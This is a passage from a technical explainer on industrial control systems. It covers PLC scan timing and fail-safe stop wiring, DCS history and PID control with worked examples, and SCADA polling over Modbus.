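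The Stop button's wiring matters just as much. Electricians use a button that passes current until somebody presses it. According to ibiblio, circuits are more likely to fail open, through a broken wire or a loose connection, than in any other way. The controller can't distinguish a broken wire from a pressed button, so a break stops the motor. The plant loses some production, but its staff learn that something needs repair. If the button instead passed current only when pressed, the program could use NOT to reverse the signal, and the machine would work normally until the wire broke. Pressing the button would then have no effect, and the motor would keep running.

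The resulting diagram often confuses beginners, because the button is normally closed but its ladder contact is drawn as normally open. The ladder symbol refers to the bit in memory, which is 1 when current is flowing, not to how the switch is built.

The arrangement protects against the most likely fault but not all faults. A short circuit could hold the StopOK input on, or the contactor's contacts could weld together and keep the motor running after the output had turned off. Emergency stops therefore normally use separate circuits or special safety controllers. Many controllers also let the engineer choose which values to keep through a power cut. This is useful for a count of finished parts, but if the controller kept the value of Motor, the machine could start by itself when the power returned.

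### How long a response takes

Suppose a sensor detects a box on a conveyor and the controller has to stop the belt. The signal first passes through an input filter, which blocks any change shorter than a set time. Mechanical contacts bounce when they close, and without the filter the controller could register one closure as several. The Omron controller offers eight filter settings from 1 to 80 ms, and this example uses 5 ms.

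If the signal gets through the filter just after the controller has read its inputs, it has to wait almost a full scan for the next reading. The controller then needs another scan to solve the program and write the output. Finally, an output relay takes time to move, typically 10 ms according to ABB. With scans of 10 ms, the worst case is:

5 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 35 ms

A conveyor running at 1 meter per second moves 35 mm in that time, before the motor begins to slow down. The delay could be slightly longer than 35 ms, since ABB's 10 ms is a typical value. It also depends on the longest scan, and would be 39 ms with scans of 12 ms.

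In the best case, the signal arrives just before a reading and the response takes one scan plus the two delays, or 25 ms. The variation between 25 and 35 ms can cause more trouble than the delay itself. An engineer can correct for the average delay by moving the sensor 30 mm upstream, but the boxes will still stop up to 5 mm too early or too late.

Siemens has measured the same effect on complete systems. For a 10 ms program, its *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time" via process image* reports a minimum reaction time of 12 ms, a typical time of 20 ms and a maximum of 26 ms. The 14 ms spread is longer than one scan, probably because a network connected the inputs and outputs to the controller. Networks have their own update cycles, which a signal can also just miss.

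An engineer who needs a faster response can use a shorter input filter or replace the output relay with a transistor. The engineer can also move the urgent rungs into a short program that interrupts the main one at fixed intervals, such as every 2 ms. An input can also trigger an interrupt directly. The smallest S7-1500 starts the corresponding routine within 0.4 ms, though the input and output delays remain. Siemens recommends such interrupts for only a few events, because they can arrive at any moment and lengthen whatever they interrupt. Morley ruled out interrupts altogether in his 1968 memo.

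### Short pulses and rung order

Because the controller reads its inputs only once in each scan, it can miss a signal that comes and goes between two readings. Beckhoff's *Sampling of digital inputs* lists this as a basic disadvantage of the method. On the same conveyor, a part 8 mm long blocks the sensor for 8 ms. That is long enough to pass the 5 ms filter but shorter than the 10 ms scan, so the controller would detect about eight parts in ten. Which ones it missed would depend on when they arrived. The controller is sure to detect every part only if each signal lasts longer than the longest scan.

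Manufacturers have several remedies. AutomationDirect's *Pulse Catch* describes an input circuit that holds a short pulse until the program has had one scan to respond to it. This shows that a pulse occurred, but two pulses within a single scan would look like one. For fast counting, many controllers have counter circuits that run independently of the scan. Beckhoff sells modules that sample an input many times per cycle or record the exact time of each change.

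The order of the rungs can also delay a result. Suppose an engineer adds a lamp to show that the motor is on:

Rung 1: Lamp = Motor

Rung 2: Motor = (Start OR Motor) AND StopOK

When the operator presses Start, the processor solves rung 1, which controls the lamp, while Motor is still 0. Rung 2 then changes Motor to 1, but the lamp doesn't come on until the next scan. If the engineer swaps the rungs, the motor and lamp come on together. A 10 ms delay in the lamp would be too short to notice, but in a chain of ten rungs in reverse order, the last result arrives nine scans late, or 90 ms.

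An electrician trained on relay panels had no reason to expect this. The order of the lines in a relay diagram is only a matter of layout, because current reaches all the coils at the same time. The resemblance between the two kinds of diagram helped sell the PLC, but it is misleading on this point.

A related mistake is using the same output on two rungs. If rung 5 turns a pump on and rung 40 turns it off, the output image keeps only the later result, and the pump never runs. An electrician watching rung 5 on the programming screen would see every contact closed but the pump still off.

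### Timers, counters and sequences

The most common timer delays switching something on. While its input is on, it adds up the elapsed time, and when this reaches a preset value it turns on a "done" bit. If the input goes off, the timer returns to zero. A two-speed motor that has to spend its first 10 seconds at low speed needs one timer, which starts when the Run bit comes on, and two further rungs:

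Low speed = Run AND NOT Done

High speed = Run AND Done

The motor always starts at low speed, and the program can never command both speeds at once. The 10-second delay may last about one scan longer, because the program reads the done bit only when it reaches these rungs. The extra time is trivial for this motor but would be a serious error for a 20 ms timer.

The same motor might have a sensor that shuts it down if it vibrates too much, and keeps it off until somebody presses Reset. The rule for the fault bit is:

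Fault = Vibration OR (Fault AND NOT Reset)

This form was wrong for the motor but is right here. If the engineer wrote (Vibration OR Fault) AND NOT Reset, an operator could keep a shaking machine running by holding down the Reset button. The engineer has to decide which signal should take priority and place the brackets accordingly.

A counter has to count parts and not scans. A part that spends 200 ms in front of a sensor is there for 20 scans, and a rung that added one whenever the sensor was on would count it 20 times. The program therefore looks for the change from off to on:

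Rung 1: New part = Sensor AND NOT Previous

Rung 2: Previous = Sensor

In the first scan after the part arrives, Sensor is 1 and Previous is still 0, so New part comes on and the counter adds one. Rung 2 then sets Previous to 1, which turns New part off in the next scan. If the engineer swapped the rungs, Previous would already equal Sensor when the controller evaluated New part, so the counter would never advance.

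To run a sequence of operations, the program stores the number of the current step. A drilling machine might have four steps: clamp the part, advance the drill, withdraw it and release the part. In step 2, the program turns on the drill feed and checks whether the depth switch has closed. If it has, the program changes the step number to 3. If not, the processor continues with the rest of the program and checks the switch again in the next scan.

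People who have programmed other computers tend to write a loop that waits for the depth switch. In a PLC this would hold up every other rung, including the one for the Stop button, until the watchdog ended the scan. The step method avoids this, but a broken switch would leave the machine in step 2 indefinitely, so engineers usually give each step a timer that raises an alarm if the step takes too long.

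The step number also makes faults easier to find than on a relay panel. The screen can show that the machine is in step 2 and waiting for the depth switch, though the electrician still has to work out whether the switch or the drill is at fault.

PLCs now also do work that relays never did. The US government's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (NIST, 2023) lists their functions as logic, timing and counting, as well as arithmetic, PID control, communications and data processing.

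### The languages of IEC 61131-3

For more than 20 years, each manufacturer had its own programming languages. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a common standard, IEC 61131-3, in 1993. The motor rule looks like this in its version of ladder logic, the ladder diagram:

```
|      Start        StopOK        Motor  |
|--+----] [----+------] [----------( )---|
|  |           |                         |
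|  |   Motor   |                         |
|  +----] [----+                         |
```

In structured text, which resembles the programming language Pascal, it is one line:

```
Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND StopOK;
```

The two versions do the same thing. The ladder diagram takes more space, but an electrician can watch it on a screen while the machine runs and find the contact that is open. Structured text is much more compact when a program has to calculate an average or search a list of recipes, which are awkward to draw as contacts and coils. It also makes it easy to write a loop that can overrun the scan.

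| Language | What the engineer writes or draws | Typical use | In the 2025 edition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder diagram | Contacts and coils on rungs | Interlocks and motor control | Yes |
| Function block diagram | Boxes joined by lines that carry values | Continuous control | Yes |
| Structured text | Statements, conditions and loops | Calculations and data handling | Yes |
| Sequential function chart | Steps joined by the conditions for moving on | Sequences and batches | Yes, as a way to organize programs |
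| Instruction list | One short command per line | Small, fast programs on early controllers | No |

In a function block diagram, the motor rule would be an OR box whose result feeds an AND box, with a line from the AND box's output back to an input of the OR box. A sequential function chart suits the drilling machine better. Each of the four steps is a box, and the line from step 2 to step 3 is marked with the condition that the depth switch has closed. The engineer writes the conditions and actions in one of the other languages.

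The current fourth edition of the standard, IEC (2025), includes ladder diagram, function block diagram and structured text, with the sequential function chart as an additional set of elements. Many descriptions of the standard are out of date and still mention five languages. The previous edition, IEC (2013), included instruction list but marked it as deprecated, meaning that engineers should stop using it for new work, and the 2025 edition removed it. According to the Serbian standards institute's catalog, ISS's *IEC 61131-3* (2025), the new edition came out on May 22, 2025, and the 2013 one has been withdrawn. Instruction list will probably survive in factories for many years, because a plant has little reason to rewrite a program that works.

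The standard also defines ready-made blocks for timing, counting, detecting changes and latching a bit, so engineers don't have to build them from rungs. But it hasn't made programs fully interchangeable. IEC lists the features in tables, and each manufacturer states which ones its product supports. Controllers also differ in how they address inputs and organize memory. An engineer who knows one brand can read a program for another, but moving the program usually takes some rewriting.

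### What "deterministic" means

Engineers often call PLCs deterministic, a word that covers two separate properties. First, if the controller starts a scan with the same program, input image and stored values, it produces the same outputs. Second, it responds to an input within a time limit that the engineer can calculate in advance, such as the 35 ms for the conveyor.

Neither property requires all scans to take the same time. A cycle that varies between 7 and 12 ms is deterministic as long as it has a known upper limit. But the limit holds only under the conditions the engineer assumed. If somebody later adds a long calculation or connects more operator screens, the scans may get longer. The watchdog catches only the worst cases. With the default setting of 150 ms, scans could become ten times longer than the engineer planned without triggering it.

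Even though the program handles its inputs consistently, the same events on the machine can produce different results, because the inputs are only samples of those events. Two identical 8 ms pulses can have different effects if one arrives during a reading and the other between readings.

A deterministic program can still be wrong. If an engineer writes the motor rule with NOT StopOK instead of StopOK, the motor won't start in normal conditions. But if the Stop button's wire breaks, StopOK becomes 0, so the operator can start the motor and the Stop button can't stop it. The controller runs the faulty rule within the same 35 ms as the correct one, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

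Even a correct rule can use only the signals the controller receives. Motor = 1 means the program has ordered the motor to run. If a fuse has blown, the motor stands still, and the controller cannot detect this unless an electrician has connected a second signal confirming that the contactor has closed or the shaft is turning.

Engineers can't test every combination of inputs and stored bits either. A small program with 20 on/off inputs and 20 stored bits has about a trillion, and trying each one for a single 10 ms scan would take nearly 350 years. Many could never occur, but it isn't always obvious which. Engineers therefore run the program in a simulator and then test the most important faults on the real machine, for example by disconnecting the Stop button's wire while the motor is running.

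## How a distributed control system regulates a continuous process

By the early 1970s a factory could afford a programmable controller for each machine, but a refinery is harder to divide into separate machines. Its temperatures, pressures, flows and levels affect one another, so the operators need to see them together. A central computer made that possible, but its failure could stop every control loop at once. A distributed control system (DCS) divides the loops among many small controllers and connects them by a data link to the operators' shared screens. Honeywell in the United States and Yokogawa in Japan both introduced one in 1975.

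### Exxon's specification and two first systems

In 1973 Exxon's research company was looking for a partner to develop a digital control system. In *Development of Process Control Systems*, Caro (2022) recalls visiting the company's offices as a software manager for the instrument maker Foxboro. Exxon's specification, more than 700 pages long, described a central computer linked to satellite computers, each regulating one area of a plant. Foxboro declined because its management decided it had too few developers.

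Honeywell took the job. It had been working on a digital controller since 1969, according to McMahon, but had not solved the problems of cost and reliability. It had reason to persist because it wanted to leapfrog Foxboro, which made the best analog controllers. IBM built a mainframe version of the same specification, installed it at one Exxon refinery and took it no further.

Honeywell tested its system, the TDC 2000, in 1975 at Exxon's refinery in Sarnia, Ontario, Kennecott's copper smelter in Garfield, Utah, and several other sites. It formally unveiled the system in Houston in 1976, at the annual show of the Instrument Society of America (now the International Society of Automation, or ISA). Yokogawa had announced its own system, CENTUM, at a press conference on June 19, 1975, according to the company's *CENTUM History*.

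Yokogawa and Honeywell each claim the first distributed control system (DCS). Yokogawa (2025) repeated its claim for CENTUM's fiftieth anniversary. Control's *Honeywell looks ahead and behind to empower change* (2025) quoted the head of Honeywell's process business, who called the Exxon installation in Canada the first DCS. Yokogawa has a precise date for its announcement, and Honeywell can name the plants that had its equipment in the same year, but neither fact settles whose system controlled a plant first.

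In the early systems, one controller typically handled eight loops. A textbook footnote on the website Technocrazed describes the TDC 2000's data link as a thick coaxial cable. A separate device, the Hiway Traffic Director, coordinated communication on the cable so that two units didn't transmit at once. The screens imitated the dials that operators already knew. Not all of them displayed color. When Richardson asked Foxboro's sales staff about color displays for International Paper, one of them laughed and said nobody saw any use for color.

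Accounts of the TDC 2000 disagree about its processor. McMahon calls the Intel 8080, announced in 1974, the breakthrough that allowed one microprocessor to handle several loops, but doesn't say that Honeywell used it. Technocrazed says the original machine had no microprocessor chips and that its processors filled whole circuit boards. ISA's *Top tech 75 years of automation milestones* says the TDC 2000 used microprocessors but doesn't name one. VAXBarn's *Honeywell TDC2000*, the catalog of a private computer collection, lists a General Instrument CP1600 in two surviving units.

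The production controllers in the TDC 2000 most likely used the CP1600. Honeywell helped develop the chip, which came out in February 1975, and used it in other process control equipment. The description of whole-board processors may refer to the trial systems, which Honeywell was building around the time the chip came out, or to another part of the TDC 2000. The CP1600 also needed many supporting chips, so even a controller that used one would have had a crowded board.

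### When one controller fails

Honeywell had also sold the older kind of system, a package for direct digital control built around a single DDP-516 computer (Honeywell, 1968). If a plant divides 200 loops among 25 controllers and one controller stops, it loses automatic control of only eight loops, whereas it would lose all 200 if a single computer ran them and stopped.

The valves on those eight loops either stay where they are or move to a safe position that engineers chose in advance. Operators see that controller's readings become invalid, while the rest of the display keeps updating. They may be able to work the eight valves by hand until a technician replaces the faulty controller.

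Dividing the loops among controllers means that the plant almost never loses all of them at once, but it does not by itself reduce the total amount of control lost. Suppose the central computer runs all 200 loops and meets the 1960s target of 99.95 percent availability, so it is down about 4.4 hours a year. If each of the 25 controllers runs eight loops and is equally reliable, they are down for a combined 110 hours a year. Both arrangements lose about 880 loop-hours a year. The advantage of dividing the loops depends on the controllers failing independently. If they all share a power supply, its failure would stop them all at once.

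The number of loops is also a crude measure, because some loops matter much more than others. If one controller runs both of a boiler's feedwater pumps, its failure can shut down the boiler, just as the failure of a central computer would. Engineers therefore put the two pumps in such a pair on different controllers.

The whole plant still shares the operators' screens and the data link. Ultrasystems' *Direct Digital Boiler Control Systems for the Navy Small Boiler Equipment* (1983) surveyed 16 systems for the US Navy. In most of them, each controller had its own memory and was electrically isolated from the operator station and the link. If the station or the link failed, the controller kept regulating the boiler at its last setpoints.

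The operators, however, could no longer see what it was doing. Ed Bullerdiek, who led the control group at a Detroit refinery, told the trade magazine Control that most plants would shut down if they couldn't restore the view quickly. Plants therefore usually have several operator stations and two data links.

### From the flow transmitter to the valve

Suppose a controller has to regulate the flow of water through a pipe. A flow transmitter, which is a sensor with electronics to send its reading some distance, covers the range from 0 to 200 liters per minute. It reports the flow as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA), with 4 mA for the bottom of the range and 20 mA for the top:

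Percent of range = (current − 4) ÷ 16 × 100

A current of 12 mA is therefore 50 percent of the range, or 100 liters per minute.

A current suits this job better than a voltage because it is the same everywhere in a simple circuit. A voltage would drop along several hundred meters of wire, making the reading too low. The scale starts at 4 mA so that the controller can distinguish an empty pipe from a broken wire, which gives 0 mA. The 4 mA can also power the transmitter, so one pair of wires carries both power and signal.

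If the water is flowing at 100 liters per minute and the operator raises the setpoint from 100 to 120, the signal makes the following trip:

1. The transmitter measures 100 liters per minute and sets the current to 12 mA.
2. The input module passes the current through a 250-ohm resistor, which produces 3 volts, and converts this voltage to a number.
3. The controller scales the number to 50 percent and checks that the current was within its normal limits.
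4. It subtracts 50 from the new setpoint, 60 percent, to get an error of 10 points. From this it calculates that the valve, now 40 percent open, should be 45.5 percent open.
5. The output module turns 45.5 percent into a current of 11.28 mA.
6. A positioner on the valve converts the current to air pressure, which moves the valve until it is 45.5 percent open.

More water flows, the transmitter's current rises, and the controller repeats the calculation a second later.

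Some flow transmitters need an extra step. A common type measures the drop in pressure across a plate with a hole in it, which is proportional to the square of the flow. At half the maximum flow, the pressure drop is a quarter of its maximum, so a transmitter that reports the pressure drop directly sends 8 mA. The controller has to take the square root to get 50 percent. If an engineer forgets this, the screen shows 25 percent and the controller opens the valve much too far.

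McMahon points out that ISA approved the 4–20 mA standard in 1975, just as digital controllers were making obsolete the analog equipment it was meant for. The signal outlasted that equipment because a transmitter works the same way whether an analog or a digital controller reads its current.

### Function blocks

Engineers set up a loop like this one by connecting function blocks from the controller's library instead of writing a program. Each block is a reusable piece of software that does one job. For the water pipe, an analog input block scales the measurement, a PID block calculates the correction and an analog output block sends the result to the valve. The engineer then fills in the range, the setpoint limits and the tuning values.

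An engineer who had surveyed the TDC 2000 and its rivals reported in a letter of about 1981 that "configuring" had reduced the need for software specialists almost to zero, and was struck that these advanced systems still relied on PID. *25 Years Ago in IEEE Control Systems Magazine* (2006) reprints the letter. The Navy survey counted 40 kinds of calculation in one maker's library and 55 in another's, and noted that the makers had deliberately used terms that power plant engineers already knew. Modicon had similarly sold a computer that electricians could program with relay diagrams.

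Function blocks were older than the DCS. Caro remembers them in Foxboro's central-computer systems, and Exxon's specification linked them in a similar way. Dow Chemical instead built its own control system, MOD5, around FORTRAN programs, one for each type of equipment, such as a distillation column or a heat exchanger. Dow wrote each program for the most complicated unit it had, and an engineer with a simpler unit activated only the lines that applied. Caro thinks Dow automated its plants more fully than any customer of the commercial suppliers, but at great cost. By 2000 Dow no longer wanted to pay for new versions. Foxboro tried to move Dow's software to its own DCS but failed to produce a working demonstration, and the contract went to ABB.

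### The PID calculation

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The proportional part responds to the present error, the integral part to the error accumulated over time, and the derivative part to how fast the error is changing. In one common form, the rule is:

```
u = u0 + K × [ e + (1/Ti) × ∫ e dt + Td × de/dt ]
```

Here u is the output to the valve, u0 is the output when control began, and e is the error. The engineer chooses the gain K, the integral time Ti and the derivative time Td.

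A digital controller reads the measurement at intervals, so it replaces the integral with a sum and the rate of change with a difference. Many controllers calculate only the change in output since the last sample:

```
Δu = K × [ (e − e1) + (T/Ti) × e + (Td/T) × (e − 2×e1 + e2) ]
```

T is the time between samples, e1 is the previous error and e2 is the one before that. T has to be constant, because a late sample would give the integral part too little weight. A PLC whose scan varies in length should therefore run its PID calculation at fixed intervals, outside the main program.

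For the water pipe, let the gain be 0.5, the integral time 10 seconds and the sample time 1 second, with no derivative part. When the operator raises the setpoint, the error jumps from 0 to 10:

Δu = 0.5 × [(10 − 0) + (1/10) × 10] = 0.5 × 11 = 5.5

The valve opens by 5.5 points, from 40 to 45.5 percent. A second later, the flow has risen and the error is 8:

Δu = 0.5 × [(8 − 10) + (1/10) × 8] = 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.6

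The valve closes by 0.6 points, although the flow is still below its setpoint. Because the error is shrinking, the proportional part reduces the opening faster than the integral part increases it.

The next table continues the example on the assumption that each extra point of valve opening eventually raises the flow by 2 points, with a lag of about five seconds.

| Seconds after the change | Error | Proportional part | Integral part | Valve opening |
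|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 45.5% |
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 44.9% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 44.5% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 44.1% |
| 30 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 44.7% |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 45.0% |

The proportional part accounts for most of the valve's movement at first, then shrinks to zero with the error. By the end, the integral part alone holds the valve in its new position. Without the integral part, the flow would never reach the setpoint, because a proportional controller opens the valve further only while there is an error. In this example, the flow would settle 5 points short, where an error of 5 opens the valve by 2.5 points and the extra opening raises the flow by 5.

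With these settings, the flow takes about 40 seconds to come within half a point of the setpoint. A higher gain or a shorter integral time would make this faster, but if the engineer goes too far, the controller opens the valve for an error that is already shrinking. The flow then overshoots the setpoint, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

Engineers usually leave out the derivative part for flows, because it amplifies the noise in flow readings. It can also exaggerate the response to a sudden change of setpoint. With a derivative time of 2 seconds, it would have opened the valve by another 10 points at the first sample in the example and closed it by another 12 at the second. Many controllers avoid this by applying the derivative part to the measurement instead of the error. The derivative part is most useful for quantities that change slowly, such as the temperature of a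 large tank, where it can begin to reduce the heating before the tank reaches its setpoint.

Tuning values do not always transfer between brands. Rob Burgman, an automation engineer at a Michigan pigment plant, told Control that in his experience two makers' PID controllers had not worked the same way. Some makers multiply all three parts by the gain, and others multiply only the proportional part. Some ask for the integral time in seconds and others in minutes, so an engineer who meant 10 seconds but typed 10 into a controller that expects minutes would make the integral part 60 times too weak.

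### Integral windup and cascade loops

The integral part causes trouble when the valve has reached its limit. Suppose the water supply loses pressure, and the flow stays 20 points below its setpoint even with the valve fully open. The controller keeps adding 0.5 × (1/10) × 20 = 1 point to its sum each second. After five minutes it calculates an output of 400 percent, while the valve is still at 100 percent.

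Then the pressure returns, and the flow jumps to 20 points above the setpoint. The controller should start closing the valve at once. Instead, its output drops to 379 percent and then falls by only 1 point a second, so the valve stays wide open for more than four and a half minutes. Engineers call this integral windup.

The usual remedy is to keep the output within the valve's limits. If the controller had held the output at 100 percent throughout, the first sample after the pressure returned would have moved the valve to 79 percent. This is easy with the form of the rule that calculates only changes, because the controller adds each change to the last output it actually sent.

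Windup can also occur in a cascade, where one controller sets another's setpoint. For example, a steam-heated tank might need to stay at 80 degrees. With a single loop, the temperature controller moves the steam valve directly. If the steam pressure drops, less steam passes through the valve, but the controller doesn't respond until the tank has begun to cool, which may take several minutes.

In a cascade, the temperature controller calculates how much steam the tank needs and sends this figure as a setpoint to a flow controller, which moves the valve. When the steam pressure drops, the flow controller detects the change within a second or two and opens the valve further, before the temperature has changed noticeably. This works only if the inner (flow) loop is much faster than the outer (temperature) loop. If the steam valve reaches its limit, the flow controller must also signal this to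 the temperature controller, which will otherwise keep raising the setpoint, a problem called integral windup.

To add a cascade with pneumatic controllers, an engineer had to run new tubing. In a DCS, the engineer draws a line between two function blocks. If the blocks are in different controllers, the cascade also depends on the data link between them, so engineers try to keep both loops in the same controller.

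### Backup controllers

A plant that can't tolerate the loss of even eight loops can add a second controller that takes over if the first fails. The standby has to run the same program and continuously copy the working controller's integral sums, setpoints and outputs. Once the water pipe in the example has settled, the valve's extra opening comes entirely from the integral sum, so a standby that started with that sum at zero would move the valve back to 40 percent.

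According to Ultrasystems, the instrument company Fischer & Porter sold a system in which a backup controller tracked the main one and took over when it detected a fault. Rosemount still used a central computer and protected it with a separate analog controller. The computer updated that controller's memory once a second.

International Paper developed its own version with its rugged ROLM computers. Two computers ran identical programs and exchanged data, and either could control the process. Richardson wrote the software that transferred control between them, and a separate device prevented both from trying to take control at once. The team estimated that a takeover had to finish in less than a quarter of a second to avoid disturbing the process, and Richardson's program checked every 20 milliseconds whether one was necessary. After using the arrangement on the pulp digesters at Texarkana,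 Texas, the company trusted it enough to open a mill at Mansfield, Louisiana, in 1981 without backup manual controls, so the mill stopped if both computers did.

A second controller protects against hardware failure in the first, but not against faults the two share. The paired computers at International Paper used the same sensors and valves, so switching computers did not help when a valve stuck. They also ran the same software, so a bug that stopped the first computer could stop the standby too.

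In a comparison with Honeywell, Yokogawa advertises 99.99999 percent availability for CENTUM, or about three seconds of downtime a year. That figure covers only Yokogawa's own equipment, not the rest of the control loop. Plant engineers also report that the controllers are seldom the problem. Jorge Cano, who worked at a large Mexican metals complex, told Control that he had never seen any part of a distributed control system fail, and that his problems came from bad wires, power feeds and PLCs.

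### Distributed in name

Control's article, written almost 30 years after the TDC 2000 came out, calls the system "anything but distributed." Every measurement still went to one central control room, where shared controllers processed it, and every command went back from there. Plants also gave up what engineers call single-loop integrity, because a failed controller now affected eight loops instead of one.

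The criticism is right about location, and even the history given by Honeywell and its largest customer, ExxonMobil, supports it. *ExxonMobil, Honeywell Discuss 50 Years of Distributed Control System Evolution* (Purdum, 2025) summarizes a discussion in which the companies' engineers divided that history into three periods. The equipment was in central rooms in the 1970s and 1980s, began moving into outlying buildings in the 1990s, and since about 2015 has moved into modules mounted beside the process. In the first period, a fire in the central room could have disabled every controller in the plant.

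But the early systems did distribute the calculations, which was their most important improvement over a central computer. They were a step back only compared with the analog panels, and customers who wanted one controller per loop could still buy such a system. By 1983, for example, Robertshaw offered a digital system built from single-loop controllers.

Few buyers seem to have missed separate controllers for long. Michael LaRocca, an engineer at an Illinois chemical plant, told Control that he had once strongly supported truly distributed control but had changed his mind. Controllers had become very reliable, and with many loops in one controller he could change the control scheme without rewiring. Burgman's plant made pigment in batches, with loops that ran only during certain steps, and he thought separate controllers would make the plant harder to run.

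### Sales, and systems that outlived their parts

The TDC 2000 sold well from the start. Several rivals soon followed, but Foxboro and Taylor waited until the early 1980s to protect their analog businesses. McMahon gives annual shipments by US manufacturers in a statistical category that began in 1981 and roughly corresponds to DCSs. Shipments rose from $420 million in 1981 to just over $1 billion in 1989 and peaked at $1.55 billion in 1996. They were still $1.4 billion in 2001 but fell to $689 million in 2003.

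McMahon suspects that the figures fell partly because suppliers were reporting more of their income as software or services. That is plausible, since plants were not going back to analog control. The figures also exclude foreign makers such as Yokogawa, which reports in *Distributed Control System (DCS)* that more than 30,000 facilities in over 100 countries now have its CENTUM system.

Honeywell's success made it the only supplier that Exxon, Mobil and Union Carbide considered for new systems, Caro writes, and engineers there who later wanted competitive bids found that they were locked in to it. By 2014 ExxonMobil had hundreds of TDC 2000s and their successors, TDC 3000s, near the end of their service lives. It responded in part by campaigning for open standards that would let it mix equipment from different suppliers.

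ExxonMobil also responded by keeping its old systems running. Automation World's *Another Challenge From ExxonMobil* explains that replacing a DCS is expensive, risky and disruptive, and that ExxonMobil had built many of its own displays and supervisory programs on top of the TDC 3000. The obstacle was the supply of parts, because production of a Motorola processor from 1990 was due to end and a network chip had been out of production since the early 2000s.

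Honeywell's solution was software that imitates the old hardware on modern equipment, so ExxonMobil's programs can run without a rewrite. It came out in February 2018, seven years after the two companies first met about the problem, according to Control's *Honeywell rises to Exxon Mobil challenge*. In 2025 ExxonMobil was planning to move all its TDC 3000s to the new platform. Honeywell says plants can make the move without shutting down.

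The systems in this program are newer than the original DCS machines of 1975, whose fiftieth anniversary the companies celebrated in 2025. The TDC 3000 dates from about 1985, and the oldest ExxonMobil systems that Control mentions date from the 1980s. Some of these systems have run for more than 30 years, about twice as long as McMahon's estimate for the whole era of electronic analog control.

Yokogawa also released a tenth generation of CENTUM for the anniversary, which it markets to owners of old Honeywell systems. The company offers to replace the controllers, screens and data link while leaving the transmitters, wiring and terminal boards in place. The new controllers can read the old transmitters because both use 4–20 mA signals.

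## How SCADA systems supervise equipment and how plant networks connect it

A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system lets a few operators in one control center supervise equipment at many sites, while a controller at each site runs the equipment from moment to moment. A water company, for example, may have pumps and tanks at dozens of sites across a county, most of them unstaffed. In a refinery, by contrast, the controllers and operators share one site, so a fast cable can connect them.

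### From the tank to the operator's screen

A central computer, or control server, communicates with a PLC or a remote terminal unit (RTU) at each site. An RTU reads sensors and switches outputs much as a PLC does, but it is designed for places with little power or shelter. Some run on a small solar panel and work at temperatures from −40 to 85 °C. Sites may connect to the control center by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite.

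Suppose site 12 has a water tank and a pump that fills it. A reading of the tank's level reaches the operator in these steps:

1. The level transmitter, which covers 0 to 10 meters, sends a current of 13.6 mA, or 60 percent of its range.
2. The RTU converts the current to a number and stores 600, the level in centimeters, in a register, a numbered memory location.
3. The control server sends the RTU a request for its registers, and the RTU replies with their contents.
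4. The server uses its tag database to convert 600 to 6.00 meters and compares the result with the alarm limits.
5. The human-machine interface (HMI), the screen through which the operator sees and commands the process, shows the new level on a drawing of the tank.
6. The data historian, a database of past readings, saves the level with the time.

A tag is the server's record of one measurement or output. The tag for this level might contain:

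| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | TANK12_LEVEL |
| Source | Site 12, register 1 |
| Conversion | Divide by 100 to get meters |
| Current value | 6.00 m |
| Time and quality | 14:05:07, good |
| Low alarm | Below 3 m |

The conversion matters because the RTU sends only the number 600. If an engineer enters 10 instead of 100, the screen shows 60 meters of water in a 10-meter tank. An error that produced a believable level would be much harder to notice.

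When the link fails, the server still has the last value it received, and a screen that kept showing 6.00 meters could mislead the operator for hours. The server therefore sets the quality entry to bad, and the HMI usually changes the value's color or crosses it out.

If the level drops below 3 meters, the server sounds an alarm and adds it to a list. Acknowledging the alarm silences the siren, but the tank stays marked on the operator's screen until the level recovers. Ripples on the water could set off the same alarm many times, so an engineer might set it to clear only at 3.2 meters.

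### Commands, and what happens when the link fails

The RTU at site 12 automatically starts the pump when the tank level falls to 4 meters and stops it at 8. If the operator expects heavy demand in the morning and wants a full tank, they can start the pump early by clicking its symbol. The server sends a message with the site's address, the number of the output and the value "on." The RTU checks the message for errors, checks that the tank isn't already full, and turns on the output that powers the pump's contactor.

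As with a PLC's motor output, the command alone doesn't show that the pump has started. The pump's symbol changes color only after the server next reads a confirming input, such as a flow switch in the pipe, and this may take several seconds.

The operator could instead raise the pump's start level in the RTU from 4 meters to 7. This is supervisory control, as in the 1959 systems that sent setpoints to pneumatic controllers.

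If the radio link then fails, the RTU keeps filling the tank according to the last rule it received. The operators can't see the level or change the rule, but the tank doesn't overflow. Electrical substations depend even more on local control. A protective relay, a device that disconnects a faulty power line, has to act in a fraction of a second. NIST notes that such devices usually have enough programming to act without instructions from the control center.

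Local control protects less when a decision needs information from elsewhere. If the pump were ten miles from the tank, its RTU would get the level only through the link. Engineers would have to choose in advance whether the pump should stop, continue or run on a timer if the readings stopped. NIST's example of a railway control center has the same weakness, because the center stops a train when the track ahead is flooded or occupied. Large systems therefore often have a second control center and more than one communication route.

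### How long a round of polling takes

The server usually collects readings by polling, which means sending a request to each site in turn. NIST gives intervals of 5 and 60 seconds as examples. How long a round of polling takes depends on the length of the messages, the speed of the line and the number of sites that share it.

One of the most common protocols for this is Modbus, which Modicon introduced in 1979 for its programmable controllers. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS over Serial Line* (2006) specifies a line with one master, here the control server, and up to 247 other devices. To read ten registers, the server and an RTU exchange 33 bytes:

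| Part of the message | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the site | 1 byte | 1 byte |
| Function code, here "read registers" | 1 byte | 1 byte |
| First register and number of registers | 4 bytes | None |
| Number of data bytes that follow | None | 1 byte |
| Contents of ten registers | None | 20 bytes |
| Error check | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Total | 8 bytes | 25 bytes |

Modbus sends each byte as 11 bits: a start bit, eight bits of data, a parity bit for detecting errors and a stop bit. At 9,600 bits per second, the exchange takes:

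33 × 11 ÷ 9,600 = 0.038 seconds, or 38 ms

The RTU also needs time to process the request, and a radio needs time to switch between receiving and sending. If these delays add 100 ms per site, a round of 50 sites takes:

50 × (38 + 100) = 6,900 ms, or about 7 seconds

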